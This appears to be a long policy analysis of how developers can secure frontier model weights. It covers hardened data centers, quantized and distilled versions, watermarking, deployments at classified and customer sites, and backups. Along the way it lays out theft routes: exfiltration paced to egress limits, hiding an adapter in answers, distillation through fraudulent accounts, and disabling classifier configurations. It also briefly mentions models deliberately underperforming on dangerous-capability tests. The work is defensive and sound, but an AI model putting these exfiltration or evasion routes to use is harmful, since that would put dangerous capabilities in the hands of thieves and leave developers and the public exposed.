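A hardened data center can limit repair visits without losing much capacity. At the failure rate of the cluster that trained Llama 3, a site with 80,000 accelerators would have about 38 failures a day. If half of them needed a technician, and each disabled a server with eight accelerators, a team that came every two weeks would find about 270 servers out of service, or 2.7 percent of the site. The operator can leave those servers switched off and destroy any broken parts on the premises, so that no failed disks go to a repair company.

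RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access make SIDCs unsuitable for general use, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot deployments. Under that recommendation, the hypothetical developer would keep most of its business in the cloud and move perhaps one model, for selected customers, behind the diodes.

### Are fewer sites safer?

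In the earlier example, 20 separately run sites with a 1 percent chance each of leaking the weights had an 18 percent chance of at least one leak a year. With three such sites, the chance falls to 3 percent. Three sites would be as risky as the original 20 only if each had a 6.5 percent chance of leaking. Attackers will try harder to get into a site that holds more, but the developer can spend much more on guarding each one. If every site needs 40 people with physical access, three sites need 120 and 20 sites need 800. Thorough background checks are far easier for 120 people.

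Moving a model to a few hardened data centers reduces the number of copies only if the developer deletes the old ones. If the developer opens three hardened sites and leaves the model on a research cluster, it has added three copies.

Fewer sites also make outside monitoring more realistic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that inspectors can monitor a model's use only if they can see every place that runs it, which may require confining the weights to a handful of locations. It adds that security good enough to keep the weights there could take many years to achieve.

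Using fewer sites weakens egress limits, though. If three sites handle the traffic of all 20 regions, each needs a daily cap of about 100 GB instead of 15 GB, and the minimum time to steal a 200 GB version of the weights falls from 13 days to two. Serving only a tenth of the traffic from these sites raises the minimum to 20 days. A few sites therefore suit a model with few users much better than a popular one.

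A single flaw inside the site has wider effects. The Foundation for American Innovation describes AI training data centers as an unprecedented concentration of value, and warns that an intruder who takes over the management network can spread across a whole cluster. A hardened inference site with 80,000 accelerators would have the same weakness unless its partitions also divided the management network. IAPS points out that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems, so a developer shouldn't assume that expensive protection will keep them out.

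Cloud operators can reasonably object that customers gain less from hardened sites if ordinary regions already keep insiders out. Amazon guarantees that its own operators have no access wherever its Nitro system runs. If that guarantee holds, a customer who leaves ordinary regions gains less protection and loses the cloud's spare capacity and the safety of having sites too far apart for one disaster to hit them all. The objection is stronger when the threat is dishonest technicians or ordinary criminals than when it is a state that can tamper with chips or memory, because the makers of current protected processors don't claim to stop physical attacks.

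The risk of sabotage is the best argument for more sites. Three sites with 50 percent spare capacity protect well against accidents. If each is out of service 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, two are down together for less than three hours a year. But an attacker could hit two on the same night, leaving enough capacity for only half the demand. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* notes that data centers may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. Such an adversary could cut the power lines or destroy the cooling equipment without getting past the diodes.

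A private company can't do much about a missile or a team of saboteurs. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wants the US government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure and coordinate its protection, and a government could help defend three sites more easily than 60. Until that help exists, the hypothetical developer should put its sites on separate power grids and let a less dangerous model in ordinary regions take over the most urgent work when those sites fail. Customers would get worse answers for a while, but the developer wouldn't have to send the protected weights somewhere less secure during an emergency.

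## Protecting quantized, fine-tuned and distilled versions

A developer that keeps its strongest model in a few hardened data centers still wants cheaper and more specialized versions to run elsewhere. If one of those versions can do most of what the original can, guarding only the original achieves little.

### How developers make each version

Quantizing a model means storing each weight with fewer bits. *Replay the Curvature* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a current format that rounds every weight to one of 15 values and gives each block of 16 weights a shared scale. The scales bring the total to about 4.5 bits per weight.

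Fine-tuning produces another full-size copy of the model. An adapter (LoRA) has a similar effect in a much smaller file. The developer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to one large matrix. A matrix of 16,000 by 16,000 contains 256 million weights, while two thin ones of 16,000 by 16 contain about half a million together. With one such pair in each of 120 layers, at two bytes per number, the adapter is about 120 MB.

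Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Frontier developers routinely do this to offer customers smaller, cheaper models, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Distillation can also merge several specialist models into one, as Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes. The specialist models then remain in storage as extra copies until somebody deletes them.

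Some of the draft models that speed up serving are complete small language models, often distilled from the large one. Others are a few extra layers that take the large model's internal results as input and cannot work without it.

### Four questions about each version

The developer can decide how much protection a version needs by asking whether it keeps the capability that made the original dangerous, whether it works without the original, whether it lacks the original's safeguards, and how large it is. The table lists likely answers for the invented developer, assuming a 100-billion-parameter distilled model and a 5-billion-parameter draft model.

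| Version | Size | Dangerous capability | Works alone? | Trained to refuse? | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy | 1 TB | Nearly all | Yes | Yes | Same as the original |
| Fine-tuned copy | 2 TB | All, sometimes more | Yes | Often less reliably | Same as the original |
| Adapter | 100 MB | Only what it adds | No | Can undo the original's training | Own key, signature, few readers |
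| Distilled model | 100 GB | Varies widely | Yes | Only if the developer trains it to | Depends on its own test results |
| Draft model | 5 GB | Usually little | Sometimes | Usually not | Ordinary, unless tests show otherwise |
| Version without refusals | 2 TB | All | Yes | No | Same as the original, with fewer copies and users |

A version that keeps the dangerous capability and works on its own needs the same protection as the original, regardless of the answers to the other two questions. Its size mainly determines which measures will work.

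Developers make versions without refusals for research, because refusals can hide what a model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists an audit of a "helpful-only" version, as part of checking whether the model deliberately underperforms on dangerous tasks. A thief who steals such a version doesn't have to remove the refusals, but removing them usually takes only modest work. The greater risk is that anyone who can send the version a prompt may get dangerous answers without stealing anything. The developer should restrict who can query it, log every prompt, and delete the version when the tests end.

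### How much survives quantization

Large models lose very little performance when quantized to four bits. Ding and colleagues quantized an open model with 397 billion parameters, and it kept 99.35 percent of its score across seven benchmarks. Small models often lose more, according to *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026), but training the quantized copy to imitate the original can recover much of the loss.

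Tests of a risky skill are more useful for judging danger than general benchmarks. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, gave open models the description of a software flaw and asked for an input that would crash the program. A 27-billion-parameter model succeeded in 18 of 30 runs at its full size of 54 GB and in 19 of 30 when quantized to 14 GB. A newer model succeeded in 21 runs both at full precision and at eight bits, though not in the same ones. The eight-bit copy did worse on the easier tasks, but on the four hardest it succeeded in 8 of 12 runs and the original in 4, partly because the slower original kept hitting the two-hour time limit. Thirty runs are too few to rule out a moderate loss of skill, but they give no reason to treat a quantized copy as safer.

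Quantization can also change how a model solves problems. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) compared coding agents before and after 4-bit quantization, which made their files about 3.4 times smaller. They found no statistically significant loss of accuracy, although their largest model dropped from 13.9 to about 11 percent on hard programming problems. With one quantization method, the number of solutions a 7-billion-parameter model found without running any code fell from 17 to zero, while the number it found by running and correcting code rose from 10 to 25. A developer that tests a quantized copy without letting it run code could therefore underestimate it. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) describes longer reasoning as a hidden drawback of low-bit models, which would raise a thief's computing bill, but García-Carrasco and colleagues saw no consistent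 increase in tokens.

The evidence is thinner for the extreme compression a thief might use. The 200 GB stolen version in the earlier calculations would have 0.8 bits per parameter. Brown and colleagues compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 1.15 bits per parameter and then retrained it, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 56.5 to 54.9. At 0.58 bits it fell to 48.4. A 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 at 1.5 bits, though it got a twentieth as much retraining. A 200 GB version of the invented developer's model would probably be damaged but still worth stealing. Brown and colleagues also tried training a model to resist compression, which made it only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress.

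### Small files and egress limits

The 4-bit copy of the invented developer's model is 1 TB, or slightly more with the quantization scales, half the size of the 2 TB version. Stealing it takes 10 days instead of 20 in a region capped at 100 GB a day, or 12 hours instead of a day if the thief controls every region. A developer that has already set its cap for a 200 GB theft doesn't need to tighten it, since the thief could have quantized the weights on the captured servers anyway. But the ready-made copy saves the thief that work, which might have set off an alarm. It also fits on one eight-GPU B200 server, while the 2 TB version needs two.

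The 100 GB distilled model could leave the same region in a day. If it has kept a dangerous capability, it needs a much lower cap than the original, but developers make such models to serve more customers.

An egress limit of 200 GB a day barely delays the theft of a 100 MB adapter, which would take 43 seconds. Inference verification would slow the theft to almost five hours, if an attacker hid the adapter in one region's answers at the measured limit of 0.08 bits per token. Few security teams could count on stopping a theft in that time.

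The best protection for an adapter is that it does nothing without its base model. As long as the base is secure, a thief learns mainly what the developer or a customer taught the model, which may include confidential training examples. If the base is an open model, or the thief already has it, the adapter needs protection of its own:

- Each adapter should have its own encryption key, and only the serving software should be able to get it.
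- The key service should log every release. An account that normally opens two adapters and suddenly opens a hundred is easier to spot than 100 MB of extra traffic.
- Serving machines should load only signed adapters. Otherwise an intruder could load one that removes the refusals from a live model, without taking any weights.

### What a smaller model learns from a larger one

How much a student model inherits from its teacher depends on which of the teacher's outputs it is trained on. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes white-box distillation, which uses the probability the teacher assigned to every possible token, from black-box distillation, which uses only the teacher's text. The probabilities also show which other tokens the teacher was likely to produce.

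*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared distillation with and without the teacher's probabilities on competition mathematics. The teacher averaged 56.5 percent and the untrained student 15.6 percent. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text raised the student to only 17.3 percent, closing 4 percent of the gap. Two methods that used the teacher's probabilities raised it to 32.8 and 35.3 percent, closing up to 48 percent of the gap. A developer distilling its own model has those probabilities, so its small models may keep far more of the original's ability than an outsider's imitation would.

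A model can still learn a great deal from text alone when the task is easier. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the written reasoning of commercial frontier models improved from under 1 percent to 52 to 55 percent on grade-school mathematics. On a harder set it reached only 12 to 16 percent, compared with 11 percent after training on questions and answers without the reasoning. Narrow tasks transfer best. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) combined five proprietary models to predict which sentences readers pay attention to, and an 8-billion-parameter student kept 90 percent of their joint advantage.

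Because these results are so uneven, a developer can't tell how dangerous a student model is from its size or average score. It has to test the student on the dangerous skill itself, giving it tools and several attempts. The developer also chooses the student's training data, so it can leave out virology and attack code, then check that the student didn't acquire those skills anyway.

### One set of weights, two products

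In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners. The system card states that Fable 5 has "the same underlying model weights as Mythos 5". Fable 5 adds safeguards in the form of classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation or frontier AI development. In Anthropic's apps, a request that triggers a classifier goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Nachez's *Same model, different safeguards* reports that Anthropic describes these safeguards as a configuration separate from the weights, which it applies when the model runs. Anthropic released the next version, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in the same way, according to its *System Card* (2026) for those models.

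Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same weights, so a thief who takes them from a server running Fable 5 has Mythos 5. Anthropic considers Fable 5's cyber safeguards extremely difficult to break, but the thief doesn't have to break them. The company also thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with biological or chemical weapons. If a developer assigned security levels by product name, it would put strict controls on the few servers that run the restricted product and weaker ones on the large fleet that holds the same weights. An inventory should instead have one entry per set of weights and list every product that uses it.

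The configuration needs protection too, because anyone who can switch off the classifiers on a Fable 5 server can use it as Mythos 5 without moving any data. Changing that setting should require the same two-person approval as copying the weights. A wrong setting can last a long time. For example, Anthropic's biology filters did not run on its contractors' traffic for eleven months.

### Copying a model through its public interface

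A competitor can also distill a model from outside by sending it questions as a customer and training on the answers. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. For the invented developer, which serves about two billion answers a day, 16 million would be 0.8 percent of one day's traffic. No egress limit would flag these exchanges, and inference verification would pass every answer because the model did generate it.

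Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo about the accusation in April. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a formal warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused companies and says the six have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies say that distillation is the core of the companies' AI strategy and that the companies get around regional blocks through a gray market of proxies known as "transfer stations".

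The agencies also say that Moonshot used significant Claude Fable 5 data to train its Kimi-K3 model. Fable 5 came out on June 9 and Moonshot announced Kimi-K3 on July 16, so Moonshot would have had about five weeks to collect the data and train on it. Some details in the advisory warrant caution. For example, it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until late September 2025.

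The advisory recommends that AI companies watch for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately run at maximum usage, and share what they find with cloud platforms and other developers. It also recommends subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, but a customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing why. The measurements above suggest two simpler steps, withholding token probabilities and hiding the model's full reasoning.

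Specialists disagree about how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a gap in computing resources as the motive, noting that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that distillation helps a lot when a company has no training pipeline of its own for a skill, and unevenly otherwise. The blogger natolambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks the effect is shrinking as labs use more reinforcement learning, and that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* attributes the practice to some companies' lack of data and rejects the idea of a country-wide effort. It also noted in June that Anthropic had not publicly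 accused China's big technology companies, but Alibaba has since been named.

Distillation weakens the commercial case for guarding weights more than it weakens the safety case. Epoch AI finds that the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that Kimi-K3, which anyone can download, beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published. Perfect weight security would not have prevented downloadable models from getting this close, so it gives a developer only a short commercial lead.

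But a distiller can learn only from what the interface returns. Where Fable 5's classifiers work, the distiller gets Opus 4.8's answer or none, while a thief with the weights gets everything Mythos 5 can do. A model the developer uses only internally has no public interface to distill from. Distillation also requires a company that can already train a strong model, while a thief needs only machines to run the stolen one. Guarding weights therefore matters most for unreleased models and for dangerous skills that the public product blocks, and it matters much less once a downloadable model has the same skills.

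### Marks that help trace a stolen copy

A watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to a model's weights that identifies a copy without noticeably affecting its answers. If the invented developer used a different watermark in each of its 20 regions, the watermark in a leaked copy would show which region it came from.

Brown and colleagues spread a 128-bit message, long enough to record when and where the copy was made, across randomly chosen weights in one layer of a model. They arranged the changes so that ordinary training would disturb them as little as possible, and added an error-correcting code. Computing the mark took a tenth of a second on one GPU. After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 percent of the raw bits were wrong, and the code recovered the whole message.

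The researchers did not test deliberate removal. Their own compression method would be much harsher, because it discards most of each weight's detail and then retrains the model on 50 million to a billion tokens. A thief with copies from two regions could also compare them to find the weights that differ. Marks are still worth using because they are easy enough to add and many thieves will be careless, but a missing mark doesn't prove that a model wasn't stolen. A distilled model won't have the mark, because its weights come from separate training.

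Marking each region's copy complicates other defenses. The copies no longer share one digital fingerprint, so the inventory has to record 20 fingerprints instead of one. The verification server also needs the marked version for the region it is checking, or it may mistake the effects of the mark for tampering.

An owner needs access to the suspect weights to read a watermark. A developer can also train a model to give an unusual reply to a secret prompt, then try that prompt on a suspect's public service. But fine-tuning may erase this behavior, and a state that keeps a stolen model for its own analysts offers no public service to test.

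## Placing weights in government and customer-owned facilities

Some customers can't send their data to a developer's servers, however secure they are. A nuclear weapons laboratory works on a classified network, and a regulator may want a bank's records to stay in the bank's own building. If such a customer wants a closed model, one whose weights aren't published, the developer has to install the weights at the customer's site.

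### Four arrangements

A government region is part of a commercial cloud that the cloud company reserves for public bodies. A classified cloud is a separate set of machines with no internet connection, run by staff with security clearances. An air-gapped appliance is a sealed server or rack, usually in the customer's own building. Under a full handover, the customer gets the weight files and runs the model itself. The table shows who usually holds what, though contracts vary.

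| Arrangement | Hardware | Keys | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government region | Cloud company | Cloud company or developer | Cloud company and customer, sometimes the developer |
| Classified cloud | Cloud company or agency | A key service inside the classified network | Inside the network, for cleared people only |
| Air-gapped appliance | Customer or reseller | Developer, through the protected chips | Customer |
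| Full handover | Customer | Customer | Customer |

A customer that buys an appliance keeps the machine on its own premises but shouldn't be able to read the weights. After a full handover of the weights, the customer can copy or alter the model, and only the contract forbids it.

### Where the main cases stand

OpenAI's ChatGPT Gov, a version for US agencies, can run in Microsoft's Azure Government region, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

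The closest public case to a full handover is at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which helps maintain the US nuclear arsenal. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), as quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, reports that an OpenAI representative arrived there in May 2025 with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of the o3 model. That August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer on a classified network. Researchers from two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, were to share it, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*. The government owns the machine, so OpenAI has only as much control as the laboratory agrees to give it.

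Google sells Gemini for use in customers' own buildings through Google Distributed Cloud, its cloud software for machines outside its data centers. The air-gapped version became generally available in August 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Palmer (2025) announced in May 2025 that Google's air-gapped platform, which already had Top Secret accreditation, had also gained Impact Level 6 (IL6), the Pentagon's rating for Secret data.

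In April 2026 the hosting company Cirrascale offered Gemini on a single disconnected server owned by either Cirrascale or the customer. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) reports that the product entered preview that month, with general availability expected in June or July. Mistral and Cohere also sell private deployments on customers' machines.

Scientific American reports that Anthropic's Claude reached systems cleared for Secret data in late 2024 through a platform run by the software company Palantir. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company on the government's classified networks. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, has since ordered Claude removed. OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks in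 February 2026. A War Department announcement lists eight companies with such agreements, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

### Getting the model into the building

Suppose an agency wants ten replicas of the hypothetical developer's model in its classified data center, which require 160 accelerators in 20 servers. The developer approves ten copies for that site, adds the site to its inventory and sets an end date. The agency's security officials then have to approve the software for their network.

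An agency's building may already meet much of the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, because the draft takes its physical security rules from the government's. But under the draft, a company's own security chief accredits each site. At an agency's site, a government official does, and the developer has to accept that official's judgment.

The weights fit on one drive. The developer encrypts them under a key made for this site and sends the key separately, so someone who steals the drive can't use the weights. If OpenAI did the same at Los Alamos, the armed guards mainly protected against delay. The agency could also bring the weights in over a one-way link, which would take about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second.

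Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* describes carrying the platform's software in on a portable drive and checking it against a SHA256 or MD5 checksum. A checksum catches accidental damage, but an attacker who can change the drive can also change a checksum stored on it. MD5 is also obsolete for security because anyone who prepares the files can make two different ones with the same checksum. The invented developer should sign its files and have the site verify the signature with a key that arrived by another route.

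A cleared technician then installs the software, records the identity of every chip and looks for added devices. This visit may be the developer's last chance to see the machines.

### Releasing the key without a connection

In a cloud, the developer's key service checks each server's attestation before it sends the key. Google Cloud keeps this connection between server and key service for one version of Gemini that runs on the customer's own hardware. If the server loses contact with Google for more than 30 minutes, the protected virtual machines shut down until contact returns. Google can therefore shut the model down remotely, at least for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only model its documentation lists.

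A classified site can't keep such a link, so a device on the premises has to make the decision. The developer could send a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that stores keys and uses them without revealing them. Before shipping it, the developer loads it with the weights' key, the fingerprints of the approved serving program and the rules for checking attestation. The technician adds a signed list of the 20 servers' chips during installation. The module then does the online key service's job over the local network, so no message has to leave the building.

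The module's lists go out of date. If researchers publish a way to forge attestation documents, an online service can reject the affected chips the next day, but the module keeps releasing keys to them until somebody brings it a new list. The developer can limit this with a lease, under which the module stops releasing the key after, say, 90 days unless it receives a signed renewal. A renewal is less than a kilobyte, so it can be delivered on a disc or across a one-way link. The module needs its own clock, which the customer can't set back, and the serving program has to check the lease too, because a model already in memory no longer needs the key.

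The lease length is the hardest term to negotiate. A military customer won't accept a model that stops in a crisis because a courier is late, but a two-year lease gives the developer almost no power to withdraw the model.

Two custodians could instead release the key by hand at every restart. If accelerators failed as often as those that trained Llama 3, a site with 160 would have a failure about every 13 days, which two people could handle, but a site with 8,000 would have almost four a day.

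None of this makes the accelerators safe from the customer, who has them in a private room for years, which is plenty of time for a physical attack such as TEE.fail.

Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, told VentureBeat that any violation of the confidential computing rules shuts the server down and leaves a marker, after which the machine has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. That should deter casual tampering, but the claim comes from a seller and the article cites no independent test. Driggers also said that the model exists only in volatile memory and disappears when the power goes off. A disconnected server would have to reload the model after a power cut, so either an encrypted copy stays on its disks or somebody has to bring a new one.

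### Updates and the end of the contract

Driggers described two ways to update the Cirrascale server. It can connect to Google briefly over a private line, or the company can purge it and deliver a replacement with the new model. A swap suits a site that never allows an outside connection, but every new version requires a delivery, and the customer must let a machine that has processed its secrets leave the building. Agencies normally destroy drives from classified networks, so the invented developer should plan to send new files in and get nothing back.

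For the same reason, "return of the weights" in a contract with a classified site usually has to mean destroying them there. The module erases the key and issues a signed confirmation. Staff switch off every server, then shred the drives while a cleared employee of the developer checks the serial numbers against the delivery list. They also have to find the backups. Google's air-gapped platform, for example, includes a backup service for storage and virtual machines, according to Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*.

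This procedure proves that particular devices no longer exist, but not that nobody made another copy. If the unencrypted weights never left the protected chips, erasing the key makes any forgotten encrypted copy useless. If the customer ever had the unencrypted files, the developer has to trust the customer's statement that no copies remain.

Customers also need time to stop using a model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, which would have been September 2. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that on September 10 a senior official said about 90 percent of the move of classified work to other models was complete. A lease that expired on the last day of a contract could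 therefore cut off systems that people still depend on. Even after the work has moved, the old weights remain until somebody destroys them.

### What each side gives up

A classified site is harder to attack from outside than an ordinary cloud region, because it has no internet connection, armed guards control the doors and everyone inside has been vetted. But isolation doesn't remove software flaws. In June 2026 a US official said that one of Anthropic's Mythos models had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems (Associated Press, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that, according to the head of the National Security Agency, the tool had broken into "almost all" of them within hours. His account is secondhand and the agency declined to comment, so the scale is uncertain.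 A developer should still ask how quickly a classified site installs security fixes.

A developer that places weights in a government or customer-owned facility loses most of its visibility into how its model is used. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its models once the Pentagon deploys them, and no technical ability or "kill switch" to control them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). It couldn't detect a user extracting weapons designs or somebody copying the files, and it couldn't apply a new filter after discovering a weakness.

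OpenAI says it has kept more control. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI runs and updates the safety filters itself. Engineers and safety researchers with clearances take part, and OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks it. The company won't put models on edge devices (computers in the field, such as those on a drone). If this works as described, OpenAI's cleared staff can see misuse but can't share what they see with uncleared colleagues.

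Outsiders can't check much of what these contracts say. The Intercept obtained contract documents that describe "mission models" with "minimal refusal rates" (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). OpenAI says it rejected that wording, and the Pentagon says no active contract with the company contains it. In the later contract for classified networks, the text under the same heading is blacked out. The wording matters for security because a model that rarely refuses is dangerous in the hands of anyone who can query it, so the site needs tight control over its users as well as its files.

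Customers also give up some functionality. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems, where the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform offered no programming interface and no way to build agents. Disconnected sites also get new models late. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said the leading model may change every month and called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake.

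### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic's contracts allowed most national security work but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded terms allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and in March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the court's opinion.

Supporters of the Pentagon's position argue that an army can't depend on a supplier with a say in its operations. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that operational uncertainty arises whenever a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system. MeriTalk reports that the acting attorney general said operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Anthropic's reply that it has no kill switch answers part of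 this argument. In a parallel case in California, the government backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models, and in August the judge set the designation aside.

The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25 under a different law. It ruled two to one that the Pentagon could exclude Claude, and found "ample support" for treating its use as a security risk. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology industry association CCIA, says the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands.

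An agency with its own copy of the weights can keep using it after a dispute with the developer, unless a lease prevents this, but the agency still needs the developer for the next version. Because models improve quickly, withholding updates may be the developer's strongest remaining leverage.

### What hardware can enforce and what needs a contract

| Rule | What can enforce it |
|---|---|
| Only approved software runs the model | Attestation and signed code |
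| The model runs only on listed machines | The chip list in the security module |
| The model stops on a certain date | A lease that the module and the serving program both check |
| Usage stays below a limit | A counter in the signed serving program |
| Filters stay on | The signed program, though users can find ways around filters |
| Nobody opens the machine | Tamper sensors and inspections, in part |
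| Nobody uses the model for a forbidden purpose | A contract, plus cleared staff who can read the logs |
| Nobody keeps a copy of plain weights | A contract |

The technical rules work only as long as the hardware withstands tampering by the customer, and they cover things a machine can measure. Cirrascale offers per-token billing, and the token counter this requires could also enforce a usage license. But the counter cannot distinguish tokens used for flight scheduling from tokens used for surveillance. A filter can check the text of a request, but the text may not reveal what the request is for, since the same satellite image analysis could support a flood rescue or an air strike.

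Contract terms are weakest where the customer is a government that classifies the evidence of a breach. The developer may never learn of the breach, or may be unable to describe it in open court. A right to terminate is also of little use if the weights keep running afterwards. The invented developer should therefore tie termination to the lease, with a few months' grace for the customer to move its work.

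Risk grows with the number of sites. At the 1 percent yearly risk per site assumed earlier, selling appliances to 100 banks would bring the chance of at least one loss a year to about 63 percent. One successful break-in could also teach a thief how to open the other appliances. The developer would do better to place its strongest model only at a few government sites it can inspect and sell the banks a weaker version.

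### Deployment abroad

Driggers expects demand from countries that require data to stay within their borders but have no Google data center. For a US developer, sending weights to those countries is an export.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department created a license requirement for exporting the unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. The invented developer's model would have exceeded that threshold, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations if it trained on 20 tokens per parameter. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Other export law still applies, including sanctions and restrictions on military and weapons-related uses in certain countries. The chips in an appliance have their own export controls. US regulations exempt some transfers of unclassified software that stays encrypted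 from end to end, but providing the key can count as providing the contents. For an appliance abroad, releasing the key may therefore be the step that matters most legally.

The government can also act against a single model at short notice. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the order as an export control. Anthropic said the concern did not justify the order, but complied by switching both models off for all customers. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists objected that the models were not uniquely good at finding flaws and that defenders needed the models. *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the White House had cleared both models by July 1, after a cyber review.

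Anthropic could obey within days because it controlled access to the models. A developer with disconnected appliances abroad could not have, and under a 90-day lease many of those appliances would have kept running through the whole suspension. A shorter lease would solve the developer's legal problem, but a foreign government would see it as a way for Washington to shut the model off. Many such governments want their own copy to avoid that dependence. A developer that gives them a copy without a lease has to assume it can never withdraw the model.

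## Backing up and preserving weights without multiplying the risk of theft

A developer needs spare copies of its model weights in case a fire, a software fault or an attacker destroys the ones it uses. It cannot rely on a customer's copy as a backup, because it may never get that copy back. Each spare copy reduces the risk of losing the model but increases the risk of theft.

### What plain copies cost

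Suppose each unencrypted copy has a 1 percent risk of loss and a 1 percent risk of theft every year, and the risks are independent. The probability of losing all n copies, and therefore the model, is 0.01ⁿ. A thief needs only one copy, so the probability of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Plain copies | Chance of losing the model in a year | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1% |
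| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.99% |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 2.97% |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 4.90% |

With two copies, theft is already about 200 times as likely as loss, so a third plain copy is a bad trade.

An accident is very unlikely to destroy a widely deployed model, because thousands of replicas hold its weights. Backups matter more for retired models, which have no replicas left, and as protection against an attacker who can erase the whole fleet at once.

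### Encrypting the copies and splitting the key

The usual response is to encrypt every backup and guard the key closely. A thief then needs both a copy and the key, so the developer can keep encrypted copies in several cities. But the key, like the model, can be lost or stolen. A single key has a 1 percent risk of loss and a 1 percent risk of theft, and keeping three full copies of it raises the risk of theft back to 3 percent.

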